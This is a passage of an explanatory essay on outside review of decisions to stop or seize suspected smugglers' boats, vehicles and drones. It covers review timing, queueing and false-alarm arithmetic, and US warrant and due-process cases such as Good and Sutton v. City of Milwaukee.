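# Independent review of automated decisions to stop or seize

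## The steps from detection to seizure, and where a reviewer can stand

Police forces, coast guards, customs services and armies increasingly use software to help choose which boats, vehicles, aircraft and people to stop. Independent review means that a person or body outside the chain that made such a decision examines the evidence and can reverse the decision before anyone enforces it, or at least before its effects become permanent. "Interdiction", the act under review, means stopping, diverting, disabling or seizing a person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or cargo to prevent a suspected wrong or threat. "Enforcement" means carrying out the decision, from an order to halt up to confiscation or destruction.

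Before a drug seizure in the Caribbean on 16 October 2025, Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US body that coordinates the hunt for smugglers at sea, designated a boat as a target of interest. A drone boat found and tracked it, and a US Navy ship then stopped it and seized cocaine worth $81 million, according to *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026). If the boat had been carrying fish instead, could anyone outside the task force and the Navy have established that before the ship closed in, or at least before the boat and its cargo could no longer be recovered?

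It is unclear whether the drone or a person identified the boat. Williams, a Navy commander, writes that the drone detected and identified it, but the admiral he quotes credits the identification to the team on the watch floor, the Navy's monitoring room. Saildrone (2026), the company that builds the drone, describes the drone's job as surveillance. Neither Williams nor Saildrone describes the drone as having any part in deciding whether to stop the boat.

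### Six steps

It helps to cut the sequence into six steps, because machines have taken over a good deal of some and hardly touched others.

1. Detect: a sensor registers that something is there.
2. Classify: a person or a program puts a label on it, such as smuggler, gun, hostile drone or suspicious journey.
3. Decide: someone, or something, chooses to stop this one.
4. Stop: a crew, an officer or a weapon carries out the choice.
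5. Hold: the thing or person stays put while somebody looks further.
6. Final disposition: the step that is hard to undo, such as sale, confiscation or destruction.

Detecting and classifying produce a flag, which is only a suggestion that a boat or car deserves attention. Deciding turns that suggestion into an instruction. Enforcing covers everything from the stop onwards.

One truck in Texas went through nearly all of these steps. Tau and Burke found in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025) that the US Border Patrol runs a network of roadside cameras that read number plates, and that an algorithm flags unusual journeys for agents to inspect. In February 2025 the Border Patrol asked for a stop on a pickup and trailer that Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving south with parcels for families in Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville pulled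 him over for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. A search found thousands of dollars in cash and no contraband. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering, and the trailer was impounded. Prosecutors tried to seize the cash, the vehicle and the trailer, but eventually dropped the attempt and brought no charges. The owner of the trucking company estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers to clear his driver's name and get the trailer back. People made every decision from the request onwards, but Tau and Burke do not establish whether the algorithm or an agent reading the camera data first picked out the truck.

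A stop can be gentle or violent, and that affects how much a later ruling can repair. The U.S. Coast Guard's *CGC Forward interdicts suspected drug smugglers in Eastern Pacific Sea* (2026) describes a chase in which the boarding team began with repeated verbal commands, but the smugglers' vessel kept going. It reports no automation. In another Pacific case, a Coast Guard aerial drone watched a smuggling boat and guided in the helicopter that disabled the boat's engine, according to the drone's maker, whose account appears in the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard highlights push for drones to aid operations* (2025).

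When their automated tools are challenged, governments argue that the tools only flag cases and don't decide them. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated riskier more closely. When a migrants' organisation and a law firm challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as Palmiotto recounts in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024). EU data protection law makes a similar distinction, since its general ban covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Palmiotto argues that this misses most real systems, which assist human officials without replacing them. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this distinction in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score is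 itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

An officer who stops a flagged car at the roadside singles it out from thousands of others because of the flag. A reviewer who examines only the officer's decision can therefore find it proper and miss a mistake made two steps earlier.

### Three places for review

A reviewer can come in before the stop or seizure, which enforcers then need permission to carry out. This is usually called prior approval, and a judge's warrant is the familiar example. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, says that oversight can matter most before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm. The EDPS is writing about a system's own operators, but the point also applies to outsiders if they can act in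 time.

Review can also happen between the stop and the final disposition if the stop is a provisional hold, a reversible stop that keeps the thing in place until a reviewer rules. A court could still have ordered the return of Gutierrez Lugo's trailer while it sat in the pound. But this kind of review is possible only if the thing survives the stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. The stop was also the final disposition, so no ruling could have returned the drone.

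That leaves review after the stop, which can change only its consequences. In March 2022 a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, pulled over Alek Schott, who was driving home from a work trip, and kept him at the roadside for 76 minutes. Deputies searched his truck and found nothing unlawful. Schott sued for $76, a dollar for each minute. Four and a half years after the stop, in September 2026, a federal jury found it unconstitutional, according to Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026). His lawyers now want the judge to forbid the county's method of making such stops, an order that would come too late for Schott but could protect other drivers.

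### Who counts as an external reviewer

An external reviewer is a person or body that is separate from the chain that made the decision, can see the evidence, and can overturn the decision. Besides these three tests, a fourth is whether the reviewer must give reasons that somebody can appeal. This duty distinguishes adjudication from a veto without reasons. Adjudication is a reasoned ruling on a particular case, made under stated rules and open to challenge.

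An outside reviewer of seizures would fail without access to evidence and the power to change decisions. Both problems arose in 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades. Its External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help examine the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to EDPS.

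An operator who presses "confirm" takes part in the decision and so fails the test of separateness. The operator does little better on the other tests. He or she sees what the system puts on the screen. Operators are usually allowed to refuse, but EDPS notes that they hold back from overriding a machine because they fear it will prove right or feel unqualified to contradict it. Pressing a button also leaves no record of reasons, and public explanations do not supply them. After US forces shot down three drones near the Mexican border in August 2026, the military said the drones had posed "a physical threat" to personnel and did not give the precise location, as Stone reported in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (2026). That explanation would give an affected person little to appeal against.

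A military legal adviser, who advises a commander on whether an operation is lawful, may see much more of the evidence and write a careful opinion. But even a good adviser normally serves in the same armed force and chain of command as the commander, who can decline the advice.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a harder case because it is separate from the military and border agencies that use lasers against drones near Mexico, and it has leverage over them. In February 2026 it halted flights at El Paso's airport because a border agency had used the military's laser before the FAA had finished its safety review. The closure was meant to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it after about eight hours, following an intervention by the White House, according to Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*. In April the FAA and the Pentagon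 signed an agreement that allows the laser's use. The agreement relied on tests in which the laser was fired at the fuselage of a Boeing 767, according to Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026). The FAA's role in these events concerned the danger to passenger aircraft. The military must notify the FAA when it acts against a drone in US airspace, but the FAA does not rule on whether that drone was hostile and cannot overturn the military's decision that it was.

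A judge can pass all four tests. In *United States v. Kyle*, a 2026 case in Oklahoma, a deputy had searched number-plate databases himself and pulled up more than 50 records of one car's movements over about 30 days. He then stopped the driver for following another vehicle too closely and kept her waiting for a drug dog. The judge ruled that both the search and the prolonged detention violated the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, and granted the driver's request to exclude the evidence, according to Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search*. The ruling gives reasons that a higher court can examine. (A jury, like the one in Schott's case, ordinarily returns a verdict without explaining it, which gives the next deputy less to go on.)

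Even a judge depends on what the parties disclose. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep its plate readers out of court documents and police reports, and proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details about them. If a judge is told only that the driver was speeding, the judge can't review the plate-reader detection that led to the stop.

### Checks that answer a different question

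States also carry out legal reviews before they buy a weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Passing that review does not prevent a laser's crew from later shooting at the wrong drone.

An audit of a system's average accuracy leaves the same gap. It can lead an agency to retire a bad system, but it cannot release a driver who has been stopped. One former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that the plate-pattern programme had an 85% success rate in finding contraband, once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful interdictions based on plate patterns alone. Even if the 85% figure is right, 15 of every 100 stops would fall on people carrying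 nothing, and the audit figure for each of them would still be 85%. Karanicolas (2024) argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US government body that advises agencies on procedure, that risk assessment suits some structural harms but deals less well with harms to individuals.

A "human in the loop" is an operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This role is easily confused with independent review, but even a diligent operator is an insider. The operator may well catch errors, and a system without one is probably worse. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce the role to a formality. EDPS gives the example of Durham police in England, who used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed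 the tool. Karanicolas likewise finds the human in the loop an unsatisfactory safeguard, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

### Who decides in current systems

In Baltimore County, Maryland, software watches school cameras for guns, and trained school staff validate or cancel each alert before anyone calls the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). That month, staff cancelled a false alert, but police came anyway. Lopez's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (2026) describes the border laser, which service members used on the three drones of August 2026 after judging them hostile. The laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks when CBS News published *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026).

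| System | What the machine does | Who decides | Who enforces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boat, Caribbean, 2025 | Finds and tracks a boat | Task force designates the target; Navy staff confirm its identity and coordinate the stop | Crew of a Navy ship | Williams |
| Counter-drone laser, US–Mexico border, 2026 | Locks on; automatic checks can block the shot | Service members judge the drone hostile; an operator presses "fire" | The laser, on the operator's command | Lopez; Military Times |
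| School gun detector, Baltimore County, 2025 | Flags an object on camera | School safety staff validate or cancel; police choose their response | Police officers | Baltimore County Public Schools |
| Number-plate analysis, US roads, 2025 | Flags unusual journeys | Federal agents pass on a tip; a local officer makes the stop | Local police, sometimes with federal agents | Tau and Burke |

In all four, people still decide whether to stop the target. Machines do much of the detecting and part of the classifying. People also carry out the stop, except where the laser beam does it. The laser's automatic checks can overrule the operator, but they check things such as where the beam is pointing and whether the system has locked on, not whose drone it is.

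It is harder to tell how much of the flagging is automated. In Schott's case, the deputy got the tip through a WhatsApp group from a man he knew only as "Kiki", according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. The data came from federally operated cameras, but nothing reported from the trial shows that an algorithm selected Schott. In September 2025, an officer pulled Grace Knowles over on a drive from Virginia to Florida and told her that her travel patterns had triggered a flag. The American Civil Liberties Union published her account but has not identified the software, according to Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive*.

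Some systems can run the sequence on their own, at least on the test range. Lopez reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said after a trial in New Mexico in June 2026 that one such system had "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats. If that description is exact, a reviewer could have ruled on any single shot only before someone switched the system on or after the target was destroyed.

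## How much time a review has, and when it is worth the delay

Most interdictions take longer than an automated shot at a drone. The time left for a reviewer, once the other steps have taken their share, is the review window, S:

S = T − (detection time + communication time + action time)

T is the time from when the target comes within range of a sensor until a stop no longer works. Detection time covers noticing and classifying the target. Communication time covers sending the evidence to the reviewer and the ruling back. Action time is the time the crew or weapon needs to carry out the stop.

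Take a speedboat travelling at 40 knots, 20 nautical miles from waters where the coast guard may not follow it. T is 30 minutes. If operators spend 8 minutes spotting and identifying the boat, the messages take 4 minutes, and a helicopter needs 12 minutes to reach the boat and disable its engines, the reviewer has 6 minutes. (These figures are illustrative.)

S can also be negative, in which case nobody can review the case before the stop. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a similar problem in aviation, which Toshiyuki Inagaki modeled in 1999. In emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off, a correction works only within a short window, and the model gave control to the automation when a person could not respond effectively in that time. This conclusion probably does not carry over to interdiction. A boat's crew may be innocent, so when S is negative an agency can also choose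 a gentler stop, or none.

### What sets the deadline

When the danger is that the target will get away, speed and distance determine T. But some targets can defeat a stop without fleeing. *Drug-running submarine seized in the Caribbean* (The Christian Science Monitor) describes smugglers moving cocaine in low-riding, mostly submerged boats with valves that let the crew sink them within moments of detection. The US Coast Guard caught its first one in the Caribbean in July 2011. The boat sank shortly after officers detained the crew, and divers had to bring up the cocaine (Braesch 2011, *First Caribbean drug sub bust*). For a target like this, the time for review starts to run out when the crew notices its pursuers, so a drone that follows unseen uses up none of it, while a helicopter overhead may use up nearly all of it.

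Legislators can also lengthen T. A Coast Guard adviser told Braesch that sinking the boat was an effective way to avoid prosecution until a 2008 US law let prosecutors charge the crew without the drugs. Since then, a stop can lead to a successful prosecution even if the drugs sink with the boat.

If the target can attack, the time available for review, T, ends when the target gets close enough to do harm. An incoming missile can get that close in less time than it takes to read a one-page file.

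### When alarms arrive faster than rulings

Six minutes may be enough for the review itself. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) found that judges took a median of three minutes to review a search warrant. But the six minutes also have to cover any wait, since a reviewer may still be busy with the last case when the next one comes in.

The simplest model of this has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Alarms come at random, on average λ an hour. Review times are also random, and the reviewer can finish μ cases an hour on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the total time from alarm to ruling follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(μ − λ). The chance that a ruling comes late is therefore

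e^(−(μ − λ)S)

Suppose μ is 20 cases an hour, an average of three minutes each, and S is 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours. At 10 alarms an hour, the exponent is −(20 − 10) × 0.1 = −1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Alarms per hour (λ) | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from alarm to ruling | Rulings that come late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | 3 minutes | 14% |
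| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 37% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 61% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 90% |

Each case takes three minutes to review on average, whether cases arrive at 10 an hour or 19, so almost all of the extra delay at 19 is time spent waiting for review. At 20 an hour or more, the queue tends to keep growing, and eventually almost every ruling is late.

A low average doesn't protect the reviewer from a burst. In February 2025 a drone flying from the Coast Guard cutter *Stone* was watching the Pacific south of the Galápagos when an officer noticed a white line in the water on his screen. It was a smuggling boat, and within moments three more appeared. A helicopter crew and boarding teams stopped all four in about 15 minutes, according to Murray (2026), in *Four boats in 15 minutes*. People made all the decisions, with no outside reviewer. Had the cutter sent four requests at once to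 the reviewer in the table, the ruling on the first boat would have had a 14% chance of coming late and the ruling on the fourth an 86% chance, even if the reviewer had been idle all day. (A sensible reviewer might have treated four near-identical boats in formation as one case.)

Bursts like this violate the model's assumption that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate. The model also assumes that the reviewer never tires and has worked at the same pace long enough for the queue to settle. At 19 alarms an hour settling takes days, so a reviewer who starts a shift with an empty desk will at first do better than the table shows. The three-minute average may be too low, because de Figueiredo's figure is a median, and exponential review times with a three-minute median have a mean of about 4.3 minutes. With that mean, 68% of rulings would be late at 10 alarms an hour, instead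 of 37%. Real review times probably vary less than the model assumes. Exponential times with a three-minute median would put about a fifth of reviews under one minute, whereas de Figueiredo found that judges opened, read and approved about one warrant in ten that fast.

Adding a second reviewer to the queue cuts the share of late rulings at 19 alarms an hour from 90% to about 21%. Hiring more people can't bring it below 14%, because some single reviews take longer than six minutes. Reviewers could also read faster, but de Figueiredo infers from the review times that judges did not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full.

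Social media companies have the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Facebook has used simulated queues to manage its human moderators, treating posts like incoming calls and moderators like call-centre agents, according to *QUEST* (2021). *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) examines how to ration moderators' time. Platforms commonly send a post to a moderator if a machine's estimate of its harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This sends moderators too many posts during a surge and too few when it is quiet. The paper's algorithm sends a post only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the estimated harm from the added congestion, measured by the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion.

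Rationing reviews makes more sense for posts than for people. A driver would be less likely to get a review on a busy night than on a quiet one, through no fault of his own. If the agency's software did the rationing, the process under review would also determine which cases reach the reviewer.

The timeout rule determines what happens when no ruling arrives in time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a scale of automation on which a level-5 machine acts only if a person approves, while a level-6 machine acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time. With 37% of rulings late, a level-5 machine would let that 37% of targets go free, while a level-6 machine would stop them without a ruling.

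### Why most flags can be false

Most of the cases in the queue may be innocent, even if the detector is good. Suppose 10,000 boats pass through an area and 1 in 1,000 carries contraband. The detector flags 95% of the smugglers and only 1% of everyone else. (These figures are illustrative too.)

- Of the 10 smuggling boats, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 9,990 innocent boats, it flags 99.9.
- So about 109 boats get a flag, and 99.9 of those 109.4, or 91%, are innocent.

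One reviewer would need about five and a half hours to check these flags at three minutes each. Even if the detector caught every smuggler, 91% of its flags would still be false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that share to about half.

Stefan Axelsson showed in 2000 that software that detects network intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000.

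Requiring several suspicious signs before flagging someone can still produce many false alerts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators for each person, such as places visited or purchases made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them, and matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10^35, but the chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is about 0.0226%. If the system flags everyone who matches at least 15, it produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also had 100 real smugglers and the system caught them all, 69% of the people flagged would still be innocent. The example is hypothetical and treats the indicators as independent, but a system that looks for unusual journeys by car could have the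 same problem.

By the time a crew boards a boat, people have usually rejected many of the bad flags. Putterman (2025), in *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches*, reports that the US Coast Guard disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 boat interdictions in the 2024 fiscal year, so 27% turned up no drugs. In 2021 the figure was 41%. People had chosen to stop these boats, often with intelligence behind the decision, so the 27% is weak evidence about any algorithm's accuracy. It also isn't an exact measure of how many boats were innocent, because the Coast Guard did not explain what it counts as a disruption, and some crews may have thrown their drugs overboard.

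### When waiting costs less than acting

When operators are ready to stop a flagged target, they can act immediately or wait for a ruling. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how the innocent targets it might spare weigh against the guilty ones the delay might let through.

Let p be the share of flagged targets that are innocent, and H the harm of a wrongful stop. If the operators act now, the expected harm is p·H. (Guilty targets add nothing, on the assumption that an immediate stop always works.)

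If they wait, the reviewer clears a share c of the innocent targets, and the harm to innocent people falls to p·(1 − c)·H. But the reviewer also wrongly releases a share f of the guilty targets, and the delay lets a share d of the rest succeed. If each missed target causes harm E, these misses add (1 − p)·[f + (1 − f)d]·E.

Waiting is the better choice when its total is smaller than p·H. After subtracting p·(1 − c)·H from both sides, that gives

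p·c·H > (1 − p)·[f + (1 − f)d]·E

With p = 0.913 from the 10,000 boats and illustrative values of c = 0.8, f = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the left side is 0.73 H. The bracket on the right is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the right side is 0.0126 E. With these values, review is worth the delay unless missing a smuggler does more than about 58 times the harm of a wrongful stop. How often real reviewers catch a machine's mistakes has to be measured.

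The break-even point depends heavily on p. If p is the Coast Guard's 27% instead of 91%, and nothing else changes, the break-even point falls from 58 to about 2. A delay is therefore much easier to justify for a raw machine flag than for a boat that experienced officers have already looked into.

The queue also lowers the break-even point. If every late ruling lets a guilty boat escape, d rises from 0.1 to 0.37 at 10 alarms an hour and to 0.90 at 19. For the raw flags, the break-even point then falls from 58 to about 21 and about 9, respectively. (Late rulings also free some innocent boats that the reviewer would have wrongly judged guilty, which raises each of the last two figures by about 2.) An agency that understaffs review can therefore create a reason to abandon it.

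People will disagree most about H and E. In *Behind the scenes with HITRON* (Weydert, 2026), Captain Dan Broadhurst, who commands the Coast Guard's armed-helicopter squadron, says that even if each kilogram of cocaine seized saves one life, a single interdiction can save 10,000 lives. If E is that large, the rule will almost never favour a delay. But such estimates are open to serious doubt. Putterman's outlet, PolitiFact, rated President Trump's claim that each US military strike on a suspected drug boat had saved 25,000 lives "Pants on Fire". H varies just as widely. A boarding that finds nothing may take up a crew's afternoon, whereas those strikes had killed more than 30 people by October 2025. An agency that picks its own values for H and E can get any answer it wants from the rule, so someone outside the agency should set them.

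American courts already reason in roughly this way about property. In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, the federal appeals judge Posner (1982) had to decide whether a city must notify owners and hear them before towing their illegally parked cars. He measured the benefit of a hearing by multiplying what the owner stood to lose by the chance of an official mistake, then compared it with the cost of the hearing. The owner usually lost the use of the car for a few hours. Officers seldom made mistakes, since whether a car is illegally parked is a clear-cut question. Requiring prior hearings would have ended towing, because owners would have driven off before any notice arrived. In the symbols used here, p and H were small and d was close to 1.

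The court let the city tow first, on the understanding that owners would get a prompt hearing afterwards. For abandoned cars, the city had to give notice before towing. Milwaukee dropped its appeal against that requirement because nobody was about to move the cars and notice was easy to give. None of these decisions was automated. Posner also warned that courts can rarely put real numbers on such a comparison, and the same surely holds for c, f and d above.

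### Holding the target while the reviewer decides

A provisional hold changes the sum. The target can't run while the crew holds it, so d falls towards zero. The price is that every innocent person in the queue now bears the cost of being held, including those whom the reviewer later clears. Call that cost h. If the hold removes the risk of escape altogether, holding and then reviewing beats immediate enforcement when

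p·(c·H − h) > (1 − p)·f·E

If being held does a tenth of the harm of full wrongful enforcement (h = 0.1 H) and the other illustrative values for the raw flags stay the same, the break-even point rises from 58 to about 147. Holding the boat does the least harm when E is between about 11 and 147 times H. Above that range, immediate enforcement does the least harm. Below it, the best choice is to leave the boat alone until the reviewer has ruled and accept that a few smugglers will get away.

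All of this depends on h staying small, and h grows with time. If it reaches 0.8 H, the hold cancels out everything the reviewer could save. The owner of an impounded car in Chicago pays $150 for towing, plus storage at $20 a day for five days and $35 a day after that, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against vehicle seizures. A 30-day wait would cost $975 in storage alone. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a 30-day wait for a hearing about a towed car. It reasoned that the owner's interest was only money and that such a delay was unlikely to cause many factual errors. The Court may be right about errors, but the delay still harms someone who needs the car to get to work.

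At sea, a hold may last only as long as the aircraft guarding the boat has fuel. When the helicopter approached the fourth boat that the *Stone*'s crew had found, the boat stopped immediately. Murray writes that a mix-up over the radio then delayed the boarding team, and the helicopter had to guard the boat until the helicopter was nearly out of fuel. If the team had come much later, the pilots would have had to leave, and the hold would have ended without a ruling from anyone.

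### Ways to gain time

The most direct way to lengthen the time for review is to detect targets earlier. The US task force that hunts drug boats looks for them near the South American coast, far from US shores, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. It does this to catch bigger loads, but it also leaves more time before a boat can land. Weydert notes that long-endurance drones now let crews track smugglers for hours before moving in. With hours to decide, one reviewer could keep up with 10 alarms an hour and almost never be late.

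A longer sensor range also brings more alarms, though. Doubling the range quadruples the area covered. If the alarms also rise fourfold, from 10 an hour to 40, a reviewer who can handle 20 an hour will fall further behind every hour, even if each alarm comes earlier.

Often no ship is available to act on a detection. The Maritime Executive reported that the Coast Guard had nothing available to pursue about 79% of the suspected illegal fishing vessels it detected in US waters in 2023–24. Drug interdiction has suffered from the same shortage. GAO found that the Coast Guard's drug seizures fell from 218 in fiscal year 2021 to 112 in 2023, after it moved ships and aircraft to deal with a rise in migration by sea. While no ship is free to act, a reviewer could examine the evidence without delaying anything.

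A milder first measure can gain time in much the same way. In the U.S. Coast Guard's account of a typical chase, a helicopter crew begins with visual signals and spoken warnings, then fires across the bow, and finally shoots out the engines. A reviewer could work during the flight and the warnings if the crew waited for a ruling before it fired at the engines. In the speedboat example, if 10 of the 12 minutes of action time are spent flying and warning, the window grows from 6 minutes to 16. The share of late rulings falls from 37% to 7% at 10 alarms an hour, but only from 90% to 77% at 19 an hour, because extra minutes help an overloaded reviewer very little.

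A warning tells the crew that someone has found them, so a gentle start may keep open the chance of stopping a boat but lose the evidence against it. When the *Stone*'s helicopter reached the four boats, they had already stopped in a circle and their crews were throwing drugs into the sea. The boats then scattered.

The remaining option is to have the reviewer approve rules in advance. An agency could ask a court to decide which combinations of speed, route and behaviour justify a stop, and its crews would then apply the rule without waiting. But the court would be ruling on a type of case, so an innocent boat that fit the description would be stopped without individual review.

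People must also be able to apply the rule on the spot. In the Milwaukee case, the trial judge had allowed towing without notice only in an "emergency", which depended on whether a car endangered the public or significantly held up traffic. Posner rejected this as too vague, because it left traffic officers to make constitutional judgments at the kerb. The court upheld the city's own policy, which was to tow in non-emergencies only if the owner had at least two unpaid tickets, something an officer or a computer can check in seconds.

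## Approval before the stop: warrants and emergency exceptions

Milwaukee's officers could tow a car without asking anyone because a court had already upheld the policy they were applying. To get a warrant, an officer instead presents the facts of a single case to a judge and waits for permission.

### What a warrant requires

In the United States, the officer submits an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, that must show probable cause. De Figueiredo recounts that the Supreme Court defined this in 1878 as facts that would lead a person of "prudence and caution" to believe that someone had committed the offence. For a search, the officer must also show that evidence of the crime is probably in the place to be searched. Probable cause is a low standard, well short of proof, and the Court has since called it a "fluid concept" that no neat set of rules can capture.

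The judge must be "neutral and detached", which excludes anyone involved in the investigation. The judge hears only the officer's side, since a suspect who learned of the application could get rid of the evidence. If the judge approves, the warrant must describe the place the officer may search and the people or things the officer may seize, so it doesn't permit a general search.

Judges usually give no reasons when they approve a warrant. In Utah's electronic system, for example, the judge explains a refusal but not an approval. A reasoned ruling comes later, if at all, when prosecutors charge someone and the defence asks the trial court to exclude what the police found.

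A later challenge to the warrant offers limited protection. Since 1984, courts have admitted evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith, so a judge's careless approval can make evidence admissible that would otherwise have been excluded. If the search found nothing, there is no evidence to exclude. The person searched can sue for damages, but de Figueiredo describes such suits as exceedingly rare, and the judge who approved the search is immune.

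Many stops and seizures need no warrant. Police can stop a driver for a traffic offence. Since 1925 they have also been able to search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, because the car could be gone before a judge issued one.

### When the owner must be heard first

Owners have no say in whether a judge issues a warrant to seize their property. But if the government wants to take the property for itself, rather than only examine it as evidence, the US Constitution's guarantee of due process can require it to notify the owner and hold a hearing before the seizure.

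The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let officials cut off a man's disability benefits after a review on paper, with a full hearing to follow. Courts weigh three things:

- the private interest that the government's action would affect;
- the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

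Posner weighed the same factors in the Milwaukee towing case. The rule for deciding whether a review is worth the delay is similar to his analysis but leaves out the cost of running the review.

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Puerto Rico's seizure, without warning, of a leased pleasure yacht on which the authorities had found marijuana. The leasing company knew nothing about the drugs. The Court gave three reasons. Seizing the yacht gave the local courts jurisdiction over it and prevented further illegal use. With advance notice, somebody could have moved, destroyed or hidden it. And government officials had started the seizure, rather than private parties with something to gain.

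The other property was a house in Hawaii. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in Good's home in 1985, and he pleaded guilty to a drug offence. Four and a half years after the search, the federal government moved to take the house and its four acres. A magistrate judge heard only the government's side and found probable cause. Three days later the government seized the property and began collecting the $900 monthly rent from Good's tenants.

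The Court held, by five votes to four, that Good should have had notice and a hearing first. A house can't be moved, and the government could have blocked a sale by filing a public notice of the lawsuit, prevented damage with a restraining order, and dealt with any further crime through ordinary search and arrest warrants. To skip the hearing, it would have had to show that milder measures like these would not work.

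Good had received a judge's ruling before the seizure, which most drivers stopped on a machine's flag never get. The majority found that ruling inadequate because the magistrate judge had only to decide whether someone had probably used the property for a drug crime. The government did not have to offer any evidence on whether the owner was innocent. The government also stood to gain from winning. In 1990 the Attorney General had urged prosecutors to increase forfeitures so that the Justice Department could reach a projected $470 million.

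Mobility therefore seems to be the deciding fact, though the dissenters disagreed. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that it was only one of three reasons in the yacht case, and that the other two also applied to Good's house. A building can also be wrecked, even though it can't be moved. Rehnquist was right about the earlier opinion, and the yacht is an awkward example of urgency, since the police seized it about two months after they found the marijuana. But if the other two reasons applied in both cases and the results differed, mobility is the remaining explanation.

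### A drone, a truck and a bank balance

The case for acting first is stronger for a drone in flight than it was for the yacht, because the drone can leave within seconds and the police may not know whom to notify. But this only justifies stopping the drone. In both property cases, the Court was deciding whether the hearing could come after the seizure, and if a laser has already destroyed the drone, the owner can at best win some money at a later hearing. To destroy the drone, the authorities need a further reason, such as danger to people nearby.

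The Court held in 1986 that customs officers did not have to hold a hearing before seizing a car at the border. The same reasoning would support seizing a trailer like Gutierrez Lugo's from the roadside, since it could be moved before a hearing took place. Once the trailer was impounded, that risk could no longer justify delaying a hearing, though how soon one must follow is a separate question.

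A bank balance can move faster than either, since its owner can send it abroad from a phone before a court sets a hearing date. But it is also the easiest of the three to keep in place, because the bank can block transfers while the money stays in the owner's name. A freeze like this does roughly what the public notice would have done for Good's house. Under the reasoning in *Good*, a government that can have $10,000 frozen has little justification for taking it without a hearing.

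Freezing an account can still seriously harm someone who needs the money for rent. In 1969 the US Supreme Court required notice and a hearing before a creditor could freeze part of a worker's wages. Blocking only the disputed sum would do less harm than blocking the whole account.

Asking whether anything short of seizure will keep the property within reach seems more useful than asking whether it can move. The answer can change with technology. For example, police might use a tracking device to let a suspect truck drive on until a court has heard from its owner, though they would normally need a warrant for the device.

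### Faster approval

Police can also search without a warrant in an emergency. Every drunk-driving arrest involves a small emergency, because the driver's body breaks down the alcohol while the officer seeks a warrant from a judge.

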